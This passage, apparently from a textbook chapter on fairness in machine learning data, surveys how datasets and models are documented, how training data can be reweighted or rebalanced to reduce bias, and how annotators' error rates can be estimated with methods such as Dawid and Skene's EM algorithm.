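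Documenting a dataset might benefit its developer even more than its readers. A developer who has to write down the instruction "mark any tweet containing a slur as abusive" might notice that friends use some slurs affectionately, and change the instruction before paying for 60,000 judgments.

### What people leave blank

Most evidence about documentation in practice comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 and found model cards for 32,111 of them, or 42.8%. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained:

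| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only 30.1% of the cards with a limitations section discussed the data there, which is about 5% of all the cards. A keyword search can miss a warning under an unexpected heading, so the true share may be somewhat higher. The proportion of cards with a limitations section was also falling over time.

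The environmental section was one of the few becoming more common, and software seems to have written about 85% of these sections. Tools that train models can add a standard statement about carbon emissions. This supports Gebru and colleagues' worry about automation, because software that measures electricity use doesn't identify which people a dataset left out.

The evaluation sections tended to report one score for a whole test set, which can hide poor results for a particular group. Splitting the score by group helps, but a small group's score can look poor by chance. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments in every dialect, and the test set has only 20 harmless comments in one of them. There is about a one in four chance that it will flag at least two of the 20, which the card would report as a false positive rate of 10% or more. *Statistical and Structural Approaches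 to Algorithmic Fairness* recommends statistical tests that adapt to the size of each group and identify groups too small for any conclusion. For those groups, stating on the card that there are too few examples is more useful than reporting a precise but meaningless number.

Dataset cards have similar gaps. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) looked at 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. More than half had a file for a card, but nearly half of those files were empty, leaving 7,433 cards with any content. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had something in all five sections of the site's template, but the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up only 2.1% of the cards' text.

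Some of the warnings Yang and colleagues found are good. One dataset's creators explained that collecting data by searching for keywords and user mentions had introduced bias. Another card included a warning that female speakers made up less than half of the recordings in most languages. When creators did fill in the section, they wrote 98 words on average, which is enough to state the main problems.

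These surveys are several years old. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards from Hugging Face and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, about 60% covered uses outside the model's intended scope, and about 20% covered interpretability (how people can understand the model's workings). The sample is too small and too different from Liang and colleagues' to compare directly, but technical details still seem to get more attention than warnings.

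The largest AI companies are often more secretive than the developers who post on Hugging Face. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information, 20 of which concern training data. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and they share no information about the data used to build their models, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

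The average fell partly because the scoring became stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its list of indicators and raised the standard for several of them. It also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. But companies had also become less cooperative. 74% of those contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025.

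Releasing a model publicly doesn't guarantee that its data is documented either. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models' parameters, yet they scored 32 and 26. The parameters don't include a list of the texts a model learned from or the instructions given to the people who labelled those texts.

### Do readers act on what they learn?

Well-documented models get most of the downloads, but this doesn't show that documentation attracts users. Developers of popular models have more reason to write a good card. To test the effect directly, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 fairly popular models that had little or no documentation. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and subtracted the change over the same period in similar models that they had left alone:

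$$\text{effect} = \text{change with new cards} - \text{change without new cards}$$

They added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, and those of the comparison group by 2.4%, so the cards had no visible effect there. With so few models, the 29% rise could be partly due to chance. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, and they call for larger randomised studies.

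Downloads are also a poor measure of whether people respond to warnings. A card that clearly explains a model's bias should persuade some people not to download the model. If downloads go up, it may be only because users found the card's instructions helpful.

*Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which Karen Boyd reported that datasheets help machine learning engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data. Gebru and colleagues hoped datasheets would do this, but an engineer who notices a problem may still lack the time or authority to fix it. Neither Boyd's main result nor Liang and colleagues' experiment shows that documentation leads to less biased models.

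### Who decided what counts as abuse?

Documentation could also be thorough but cover the wrong things. *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (Miceli, Posada and Yang, 2021) argues that talking about "bias" draws attention to flaws in data and away from the people with the power to decide what the data will be. One example is Facebook's "real name" policy, under which the company cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous users in North America in 2015 because its algorithm didn't recognise their names as real. Adding more Indigenous names to the training data might well have helped, but it would not have raised the question of who gets to define a real name, or whether Facebook needed the policy at all.

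They object similarly to research on "annotator bias", which often assumes that workers' personal opinions distort the labels, when workers mostly apply categories that managers and clients have chosen. Crowdworkers who ignore the instructions risk a ban from the platform. Miceli and colleagues interviewed annotators in Argentina who earned the equivalent of $1.80 an hour, and a retired woman in Venezuela whose monthly pension was worth $1. People who depend on this work are in a weak position to dispute a client's definition of abuse.

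If the client for the invented tweet dataset tells annotators to mark every slur as abusive, all three annotators who see a friendly greeting containing a slur will mark it as abusive. A researcher who compares their votes to look for biased annotators will find perfect agreement, because the bias is in the instruction they all followed. Nobody can find that bias without reading the instruction.

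Instructions can't explain everything, though, since judgments in *Annotators with Attitudes* also varied with people's racist beliefs.

Miceli and colleagues propose documenting the conditions in which people produce data, including where the categories came from, how annotators matched each example to a category, and the working relationship between annotators and clients. They also question Gebru and colleagues' distinction between dataset creators and dataset consumers. Companies that train models often commission the data, write the instructions and relabel the results, so calling them "consumers" understates their responsibility.

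Datasheets already cover part of this. Their questions include who funded a dataset, who its creators worked for, and how much they paid the people who collected it. A creator could answer all of these without saying why the categories are "racist", "sexist" and "neither", or whether an annotator could object to them. Wan and colleagues' index goes further in some respects, with indicators for the instructions given to people who generate data and for their pay, location and labour protections.

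In *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, Ciston (2025) advises people who reuse other people's data to find out whether the funders' aims match their own, whether the original annotation instructions are available, and whether the people in the data had any part in designing the dataset. Ciston notes that many datasheets are incomplete, so users may have to investigate for themselves. They may decide from what they learn not to build anything. In an unjust system, such as racist criminal sentencing, more complete data about a group could do that group more harm.

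Even the best description of a dataset would miss some biases. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* uses "structural" for effects that arise from connections between people or places, rather than for working conditions. For instance, a route planner can improve traffic across a city while directing foot traffic away from one neighbourhood's shops. Its records of every street and shop could be accurate, so finding the problem would require watching what happens when people use the planner.

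None of this is a reason to stop documenting datasets. Miceli and colleagues intend their proposal to complement existing formats, and they agree that debiasing sometimes reduces harm. Some researchers also belong to both camps. Kate Crawford, for example, co-wrote *Datasheets for Datasets* and edited Ciston's guide. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Gebru has also worked with Eun Seo Jo on what dataset builders could learn from archivists about consent and power. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) recommends publishing "audit cards" that list the known shortcomings of large image collections, but it traces the deeper problems to the incentives of a field that treats ethics as an afterthought.

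The two kinds of reform can also support each other. Anyone campaigning for better pay for annotators needs to know what they earn now, and a record of annotators' instructions lets outsiders challenge a definition of abuse. But a company may publish a card and treat the matter as closed, which is a reason to judge companies by what they change as well as what they disclose.

### What documentation costs

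Liang and colleagues took an average of 40 minutes to write each model card. At that rate, one person working full time would have needed about 14 years to write cards for the roughly 43,000 undocumented models on Hugging Face in 2022. Those models accounted for less than a tenth of downloads, so it makes sense to start with the popular ones. A full datasheet probably takes much longer than a model card, and Gebru and colleagues expect teams to write datasheets only if the work fits into their existing routines. Some companies have therefore chosen shorter forms, which save time but record less.

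Descriptions also go out of date. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind, and some worried about data disappearing as links break and platforms change hands. Suppose the invented dataset is a list of links to 20,000 tweets, 6,000 of them abusive. If half of the abusive tweets and a tenth of the others vanish, 19% of the remaining tweets will be abusive, but the datasheet will still list 30%. Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet for each new version, but concede that data which changes constantly needs a different approach. The creators often don't know who is using the dataset, so they may not be able to warn those users.

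Annotators' privacy is a harder problem. Readers need to know something about who labelled a dataset, but a detailed profile could identify a member of a small team, and some countries may forbid employers to ask about certain characteristics. Zhao and colleagues found that vendors may withhold workers' identities and pay even from the people who commission the data. Publishing only group totals protects individuals better. But if readers know only that a quarter of the annotators spoke African American English, they can't check whether those annotators labelled the dialect differently. Annotators may also be reluctant to describe bad working conditions if they could lose their jobs for doing so.

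Companies have reasons to disclose little about their datasets. A candid datasheet may reveal trade secrets or give someone grounds to sue, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledge. Some laws now require disclosures about training data, but when the requirement is general, a company can often comply without giving details.

Finally, disclosing a bias doesn't fix it. A card might state accurately that a classifier flags too many harmless comments in African American English. That would help a developer who can choose another classifier, but not a person whose comment a platform has deleted. Cards are written for developers, and few of the people affected will read one. Showing a notice to end users is a separate measure. A card protects the people affected only if someone at the platform reads it and has the authority to pay for new labels, choose another model or cancel the project.

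## What does rebalancing the data fix, and at what cost?

A developer might learn from a datasheet that few of the tweets in a dataset are in African American English, or that most of its annotators were young men. The developer can then rebalance the data by collecting more of whatever is scarce, throwing away some of whatever is plentiful (subsampling), or repeating the scarce examples (oversampling). Weighting the examples has a similar effect without adding or deleting any. The training algorithm multiplies the model's error on each example by that example's weight, so a mistake on an example with a weight of 2 counts twice.

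All of these methods need a target distribution, the mix the data should have. If 10% of the tweets are in African American English, that may already match the users of one platform, while a forum where most people write in the dialect might need 80%. Someone who mainly wants the classifier to learn both dialects equally well might choose 50%. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) leave the target as a setting in their balancing algorithm because the right mix depends on the context.

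Collecting more data doesn't help if the new labels are as biased as the old ones, as Suresh and Guttag's hiring example showed.

### Weights that cancel a correlation

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes a simple weighting rule called reweighing. Suppose an employer hired 40 of the 60 men in its records and 10 of the 40 women. A classifier trained on these records would probably learn to prefer men. The goal of reweighing is a dataset in which sex and hiring are independent, so that knowing an applicant's sex would not help anyone guess whether the applicant was hired.

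When two things are independent, the probability of both together is the product of their separate probabilities. The share of records with group *a* and outcome *y* should therefore be *P*(*a*)*P*(*y*), but the actual share is *P*(*a*, *y*). The weight has to turn one into the other:

$$w(a,y) \times P(a,y) = P(a)\,P(y) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w(a,y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}$$

Men are 60% of the applicants and the employer hired half of all applicants, so hired men should make up 30% of the records. They make up 40%, so their weight is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

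| | Records | Share if independent | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 40 | 30% | 0.75 | 30 |
| Rejected men | 20 | 30% | 1.5 | 30 |
| Hired women | 10 | 20% | 2 | 20 |
| Rejected women | 30 | 20% | 0.67 | 20 |

After weighting, the hiring rate is 30 out of 60 for men and 20 out of 40 for women, or 50% for both. The labels, the share of women and the overall hiring rate are unchanged.

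The cost is precision. An average that leans heavily on a few records is less reliable than one that uses all records equally, and the effective sample size estimates how much less:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{100^2}{120.8} \approx 83$$

The 100 weighted records are equivalent to roughly 83 unweighted ones. Applied to each sex separately, the formula gives about 53 for the 60 men and 30 for the 40 women, so the women, whom the developer wanted to help, lose proportionally more.

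Subsampling to the same target would discard more data, leaving 15 hired men, 15 rejected men, 10 hired women and 10 rejected women. Oversampling keeps everyone, but copying the ten hired women adds no information about hired women.

Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on 48,842 US census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of high earners was 19 percentage points higher among men than among women. A decision tree (a classifier that asks a series of simple questions) predicted a gap of 16.5 points, and deleting the "sex" column did not reduce it. Resampling the data to make income independent of sex, starting with the borderline cases, cut the gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. Plain reweighing gave a somewhat worse trade-off.

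Whether a drop in measured accuracy is a real loss depends on whether the labels can be trusted. As with Baumann's bank, the data alone can't show this.

### Polling on a games console

Pollsters weight their samples to match a known population. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to a postal survey about the US presidential election and predicted a landslide for Alf Landon, but Landon won only two states. The respondents were mostly car owners, telephone owners and the magazine's own subscribers. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2015) describe this failure in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* and show that a very unrepresentative sample can still produce accurate forecasts.

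Researchers polled 345,858 users of Microsoft's Xbox games console during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. Men made up 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of respondents but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

The correction is called post-stratification. It divides the population into cells, such as white women over 65 with a college degree, estimates each cell's opinion from the sample, and averages the cells according to their size in the population:

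$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat{y}_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

Here *N* is the number of voters in cell *j*, and *ŷ*ⱼ is their estimated support for Obama. Correcting for sex alone would give each woman in the sample a weight of about 7.6 and each man about 0.5. That would cut the effective sample size by three quarters, to about 81,000, still far larger than an ordinary poll's.

Wang and colleagues divided respondents into 176,256 cells using eight characteristics, including state, education, party and 2008 vote. With about two respondents per cell, they couldn't simply average the answers in each one, so they fitted a multilevel regression, a statistical model that fills in sparse cells partly from similar ones. If hardly any older women in Ohio answered, the model relies on answers from older women in other states and from other people in Ohio. They took the sizes of the cells from 2008 exit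 polls.

On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. It was close even for women aged 65 and over, who must have been rare on the Xbox, with their support for Obama estimated at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll. Estimates for small groups such as liberal Republicans differed more from the exit poll, which is also less reliable for them.

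Post-stratification works if the people who answered are like the people in the same cell who didn't. A young Democrat in Ohio with an Xbox must be about as likely to vote for Obama as a young Democrat in Ohio without one. This was plausible partly because the cells accounted for party and previous vote, which are closely related to how people vote next.

The assumption fails when whether people answer a survey depends on what it measures. *Non-probability samples*, part of the online textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives the example of volunteering. If volunteers are more willing to answer surveys, researchers will overestimate how many people volunteer, even after post-stratification.

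The invented tweet dataset, which a developer built by searching for 17 hostile words, has a worse problem because every abusive tweet in it contains at least one of those words. The developer could weight the abusive tweets down until their share matched Twitter's base rate, but reweighting can't add the kinds of abusive tweets that the search missed.

### Helping the worst-served group

A developer who cares about the group for which a classifier works worst may prefer training data with equal numbers of examples from each group to data with realistic proportions. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of balancing the data on four datasets. Each group combines a class with an attribute, such as toxic comments that mention a religion, race, gender or sexuality.

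One of the datasets, CivilComments, is close to the comment classifier's task. In it, 16.4% of the comments that mention such an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. A classifier can therefore raise its average score by treating the mention as a sign of abuse, much as Google's Perspective did with the word "gay".

The table shows accuracy for the worst group. Group DRO is a more complicated method that keeps shifting weight during training towards the groups with the largest errors.

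| Dataset | Task | No balancing | Subsampling groups | Weighting groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is this person blond? | 79.7% | 85.6% | 84.3% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | Is this a land bird or a water bird? | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% |
| CivilComments | Is this comment toxic? | 61.3% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 69.9% |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict or follow from another? | 67.6% | 68.9% | 69.6% | 78.0% |

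The most surprising result is on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, usually the expected one. The smallest of its four combinations of bird type and background has only 56 images. Cutting all four groups to that size leaves 224 of 4,795 images, yet this gave the best accuracy of any method. A classifier can do well on the full dataset by using the background, but the background doesn't help in the subsample, so the classifier has to use the bird. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can help a standard type of linear classifier when extreme examples are common.

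Subsampling didn't help much on MultiNLI, where the misleading clue is a word like "never" in the second sentence. Sentence pairs with such a word are more likely to be contradictions, but they make up only 7% of the data, so the classifier had to learn other clues anyway. The problem was therefore minor, and subsampling threw away over 95% of the data to fix it.

Balancing data on the wrong variable can also do harm. When Idrissi and colleagues subsampled CivilComments to equalise the numbers of toxic and harmless comments, without regard to identity, worst-group accuracy fell to 51.2%.

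Weighting, unlike subsampling, can lose its effect during training. A large neural network can eventually memorise every training example, so its error on each one approaches zero, and doubling an error that small changes almost nothing. Developers prevent this by ending training early or penalising complicated solutions. Without these measures, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with weighting but only 1.5 with subsampling. Subsampling was also the fastest method, and Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first.

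### Skew that survives balancing

A developer can balance only what someone has labelled. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, studied this using COCO, a collection of photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained an "attacker", a classifier that guesses from the object labels alone whether a photograph shows a man or a woman. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They then trained a model to recognise the objects, and an attacker using that model's outputs was right 70% of the time.

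Next they removed photographs until each object appeared about equally often with men and women, leaving 6,156 of 22,826. The labels then revealed very little about gender, and an attacker using them guessed it correctly 53% of the time. An attacker using the outputs of a model trained on these photographs was still right 63% of the time.

Wang and colleagues define bias amplification as how much more accurately gender can be predicted from a model's outputs than from labels with the same number of random errors. Balancing the data did not reduce amplification, which went from 9.9 points to 10.4. The model's mean average precision, a measure of how well it recognises objects, fell from 58.2% to 48.2% because it had much less training data.

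Their explanation is that photographs contain many things nobody has labelled. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking. Children often appear in the cooking scenes, and across the whole dataset they appear more often with women than with men. A model that treats children as a sign of cooking will then predict "cooking" for too many pictures of women.

This seems plausible, but the measurement may exaggerate the amplification. The attackers got the model's raw scores in one case and yes-or-no labels in the other, and scores contain more information. The drop from 70% to 63% also suggests that balancing helped somewhat.

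Removing gender information from the model worked better than rebalancing the data. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the full dataset and penalized it whenever another network could detect gender in its internal calculations. Bias amplification fell to 4.6 points, and mean average precision fell by less than two points.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested balancing on a much larger scale. They trained more than 150 CLIP-type models, which learn to match images with captions, on a billion image-caption pairs each. Their algorithm corrects how often men and women appear (representation) and how often each appears with a given occupation (association). It drops some pairs, and about 90% of the data remained.

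Both biases shrank, but at different speeds. A model's tendency to favour "man" over "woman" for images with no evidence of gender depended mostly on the last data it was trained on, so balancing the final 10% of training was enough to change it. Associations with occupations weakened gradually as more of the training used balanced data. Briefly training a finished model on balanced data will therefore not remove its occupational stereotypes.

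The researchers also tried to deal with the unlabelled clues. They had a language model list things that might stand in for gender, such as computers and briefcases, and balanced those as well. This reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many constraints at once.

Balancing removed a disproportionate number of images of people, so the models got better at classifying objects but worse at matching captions to photographs, which often show people. This trade-off disappeared in a newer type of model trained on 10 billion better-filtered image-text pairs, where balancing slightly improved results on every test of quality.

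A good deal of bias remained even in that model. The researchers showed it a man and a woman and asked which one had a particular job. On a set of everyday photographs, it chose one sex for the most skewed job about 64% of the time without balancing and 60% with it. They conclude that balancing is worth doing but not sufficient.

### Writing the missing half

Developers can balance a text dataset by writing the examples it lacks. One method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds a copy of each gendered sentence with the gender swapped. In an example from *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), "the guy programmed at his computer" becomes "the woman programmed at her computer".

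*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a well-designed test of this method on small language models trained from scratch. The swapped copies made the training text about 59% longer. Bias grew steadily during training without the copies, but not with them. The model trained with the copies was slower to learn some features of language but nearly caught up. To test whether the extra text had an effect of its own, the researchers trained another model with the same number of randomly chosen sentences repeated. It learned just as slowly, but its bias fell only a little, so most of the benefit came from balancing the data.

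Swapping gendered words mechanically can produce strange sentences. "He shaved his beard before his wife gave birth" would become "She shaved her beard before her husband gave birth", and a model that learns from enough of these may get worse at language. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and Liu, 2026) adds context to the swapped text and discards examples that the model being debiased rates as low-quality. It reports less bias with no loss of language ability. *Bridging the Fairness Gap* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gets similar results by having a large language model write balanced sentences and filtering out the unsuitable ones.

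Changing the race or gender in a prompt should sometimes change the answer. Advice about chest pain may need to differ for a man and a woman, but advice about fixing a spreadsheet doesn't. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a dataset of 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, sorted by whether the answers should match, should differ, or could reasonably do either. Sorting the pairs this way avoids training a model to ignore differences that matter. But a language model did the sorting, following a fixed policy, so any mistakes it made are now part of the training target.

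Languages are easier to rebalance because the target is less controversial. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a collection of captioned images in which seven languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Maori, together made up 0.8% of the data. The researchers raised each to 1%, a thousandfold increase for Maori, which started at 0.001%. Performance improved greatly in the seven languages and fell slightly in widely used ones. Even 0.001% of 100 billion examples is a million, so oversampling can draw on far more examples than in a dataset with only ten hired women.

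The same researchers found that filtering for "quality" could reduce cultural diversity while improving scores on Western-centred tests, so a developer can make a dataset less balanced while trying to clean it.

### Rebalancing the annotators

The people who label a dataset are also a sample, and often an unrepresentative one. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies post-stratification to them through Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), which copies labels from groups with too few annotators.

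Suppose half the population is quick to take offence (type B) and half is slow (type A), but each tweet has labels from six A annotators and three B annotators. A group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the annotators:

$$w_A = \frac{1/2}{2/3} = 0.75, \qquad w_B = \frac{1/2}{1/3} = 1.5$$

Only the ratio between the weights matters, so multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2. PAIR therefore includes each A label once and each B label twice, for a total of 12 per tweet. By the effective sample size formula, those 12 are equivalent to only 8 independent labels, one fewer than the original nine.

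Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 real tweets with simulated annotators. They started from the share of real annotators who had called each tweet offensive, then made type A annotators up to 30 percentage points less likely to do so and type B annotators up to 30 points more likely. They trained classifiers on labels from an unbalanced group of annotators, on those labels after PAIR's adjustment, and on labels from a balanced group.

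The classifiers' yes-or-no answers were about equally accurate in all cases, but their calibration differed. Calibration here means how closely a classifier's estimated probability matched the share of annotators who found a tweet offensive. With lopsided labels, calibration got worse as the two types grew further apart. With PAIR, it stayed about as good as with balanced annotators.

It makes sense that only the probabilities became less accurate. If 20% of type A and 60% of type B find a tweet offensive, the population figure is 40%, but the unbalanced group of annotators gives 33%. Both figures are below half, so the majority label is "not offensive" either way. But a platform that sends every tweet above 35% to a human moderator would miss this one if it relied on the annotators' figure.

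PAIR helped with labels for hate speech, which were much rarer, only on the tweets that divided annotators most. The simulation also favored the method, because the two types were the only source of systematic disagreement and the researchers knew who belonged to which. In practice, a developer has to guess which characteristics affect people's labels, and weighting by age does not help if the disagreement is about politics. The developer also has to get annotators to report those characteristics accurately and find population figures for them.

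The choice of population matters here too. If 5% of a country's people speak a dialect, matching the country's population gives those speakers 5% of the say over which tweets in that dialect are offensive. A developer who thinks dialect speakers are the best judges of their own speech would need a target that gives them a larger share.

### Too few people, no group labels, wrong labels

Rebalancing gets harder as groups get smaller, and they shrink quickly when a developer considers race, sex and disability together. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 records has five from a group that should make up 5% of it. Each of the five needs a weight of 10, which reduces the effective sample size of the whole dataset to about 711. The model still learns about the group from only five people, so one unusual person accounts for a fifth of the group's data, however large the weight. Multilevel regression reduces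 this problem by borrowing information from similar groups, but it can miss what is distinctive about the small group.

Many datasets don't record group membership, and the law may limit developers' right to collect it. Weighting by class doesn't need this information. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, it raised average worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2%, compared with 78.4% for weighting by group. However, the researchers had used group labels to decide which version of each model to keep. When they chose by overall accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer who can get only a few group labels should therefore put them in the validation set, the data used for choosing between models.

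Reweighing also doesn't separate correct labels from incorrect ones. Suppose annotators marked 100 tweets in African American English as abusive and were wrong about 40. Reweighing would make all 100 count for less, including the 60 that are abusive. The average rate for the dialect might then be correct, but the classifier would still learn from 40 harmless tweets labeled abusive.

Kamiran and Calders offer an alternative called massaging, which changes the labels themselves. In the hiring example, it would relabel ten rejected women as hired and ten hired men as rejected, giving both sexes a hiring rate of 50%. It ranks applicants by their estimated chance of being hired and relabels the borderline cases. But the ranking comes from a model trained on the employer's original decisions. If the employer undervalued the kind of experience that women tended to have, the ranking will reflect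 that, and the women relabeled as hired may not be the ones who deserved the job.

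## Can the biases of individual annotators be estimated and corrected?

Neither reweighing nor massaging can identify which labels are wrong. When several people have labelled each comment, their disagreements offer some evidence of this. An annotator who often disagrees with everyone else is probably careless or biased, and a developer can estimate how often that person errs and correct for it. These methods assume that every comment has one true label, even though nobody has recorded it.

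*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method that is still popular. Dawid and Skene were concerned with medical records, which often contain errors that nobody can check against a correct answer.

### Error rates without an answer key

Their model gives each annotator a table of error rates. Someone who is quick to see abuse might have this one:

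| True label | Marks "abusive" | Marks "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 95% | 5% |
| Harmless | 50% | 50% |

This annotator's "abusive" label is weak evidence, because they use it only 1.9 times as often for abusive comments as for harmless ones. They use "harmless" ten times as often for harmless comments as for abusive ones, so that label is strong evidence. Using the table to correct labels therefore accounts for the direction of a person's bias as well as its size.

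At the start, nobody knows either the error rates or the true labels. The algorithm, called expectation–maximization (EM), alternates between estimating one and estimating the other:

1. Make a first guess. For each comment, use the share of annotators who marked it abusive as the probability that it is abusive.
2. Estimate the error rates as if those probabilities were correct. If *p*ᵢ(*k*) is the probability that comment *i* has true label *k*, the rate at which annotator *j* gives label *l* to comments of type *k* is

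$$e_j(l \mid k) = \frac{\sum_{i:\; j \text{ chose } l} p_i(k)}{\sum_{i} p_i(k)}$$

where both sums cover only comments that annotator *j* labelled. The average of *p*ᵢ(*k*) over all comments gives the base rate π of each label.

3. Use the error rates to estimate the true labels again. Multiply the base rate by the probability of each label that the annotators gave, then rescale so that the probabilities for each comment add up to 1:

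$$p_i(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j e_j(l_{ij} \mid k)$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose three people label eight comments, and one of them marks four as abusive. By the first guess, those four have probabilities of 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/3 of being abusive, which add up to 3. The four that this person marked harmless have probabilities of 2/3, 1/3, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. So an estimated four of the eight comments are abusive, and this annotator caught three of them, or 75%. The same calculation for harmless comments gives a false positive rate of 25%. Step 3 uses all three annotators' rates to revise the eight probabilities.

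### One reliable annotator against two

Suppose the algorithm has found that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The reliable one marks a comment "abusive" and the other two mark it "harmless". If abusive and harmless comments are equally common, the odds that the comment is abusive are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 9 \times \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^2 = 4$$

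Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%, so the model labels the comment "abusive", although most of the annotators chose "harmless". It would take six of the weaker annotators to outweigh the reliable one. The label also depends on the base rate. If only 10% of comments are abusive, the odds fall to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, and the model labels the comment "harmless".

It may seem odd that anyone could learn an annotator's accuracy without knowing the right answers. The information comes from how often each pair of annotators agree. Suppose annotator 1 is right with probability *p*₁ and annotator 2 with probability *p*₂, whatever the true label, and they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate *A*₁₂ satisfies

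$$2A_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

Three annotators give three such equations, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies:

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12} - 1)(2A_{13} - 1)}{2A_{23} - 1}$$

In the example, the reliable annotator agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the others agree with each other 52% of the time. The right-hand side is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04, or 0.64, so *p*₁ is 0.9. The equation has a second solution in which everyone is usually wrong, but starting from the majority's view steers the algorithm away from it. Reliably distinguishing 52% agreement from 58% takes hundreds of comments, so the method needs a lot of data when most annotators are poor.

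*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares Dawid and Skene's model with majority voting on simulated annotators. The model recovered the true label more often, by six to seven percentage points. Its advantage fell to about three points without adversarial annotators, and grew to 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed matches more often than they raised false alarms, because a majority vote can't correct for errors that mostly go one way. The simulated annotators erred independently, as the model assumes, but real annotators may not.

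A later model, GLAD (2009), also estimates how difficult each item is, so that an error on a hard comment counts less against the annotator. MACE (2013) assumes that an annotator either gives the true answer or "spams", answering from habit, perhaps by always clicking the same button. *What is the ground truth?* (2021) explains that MACE weights annotators by competence and does not discard any of them. Other researchers built the error tables into neural networks. The main network estimates the true label, and an extra layer for each annotator uses that estimate to predict what the annotator would say. After training, the developer removes the extra layers.

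### Language models as annotators

Developers now get many labels from language models, and researchers have applied the same methods to these labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses Dawid and Skene's model to combine the labels of two language models. The agreement rate between two annotators isn't enough to estimate the accuracy of each, so some outside information is necessary. The study got this information from 400 human labels, which it used to set the starting values.

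Dawid and Skene's model can do worse than a simple average when data is scarce. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, had panels of five language models rate news summaries and measured how well the combined ratings correlated with those of human experts. With 50 summaries, the correlation was 0.514 for Dawid and Skene's model and 0.518 for a simple average. With all 1,600, it was 0.561 for the model and 0.543 for the average. On a five-point scale, Dawid and Skene's model has to estimate 20 error rates for each judge. Ahn's own method treats the scale as ordered, which reduces this to five numbers per judge, and it had the highest correlation with both amounts of data.

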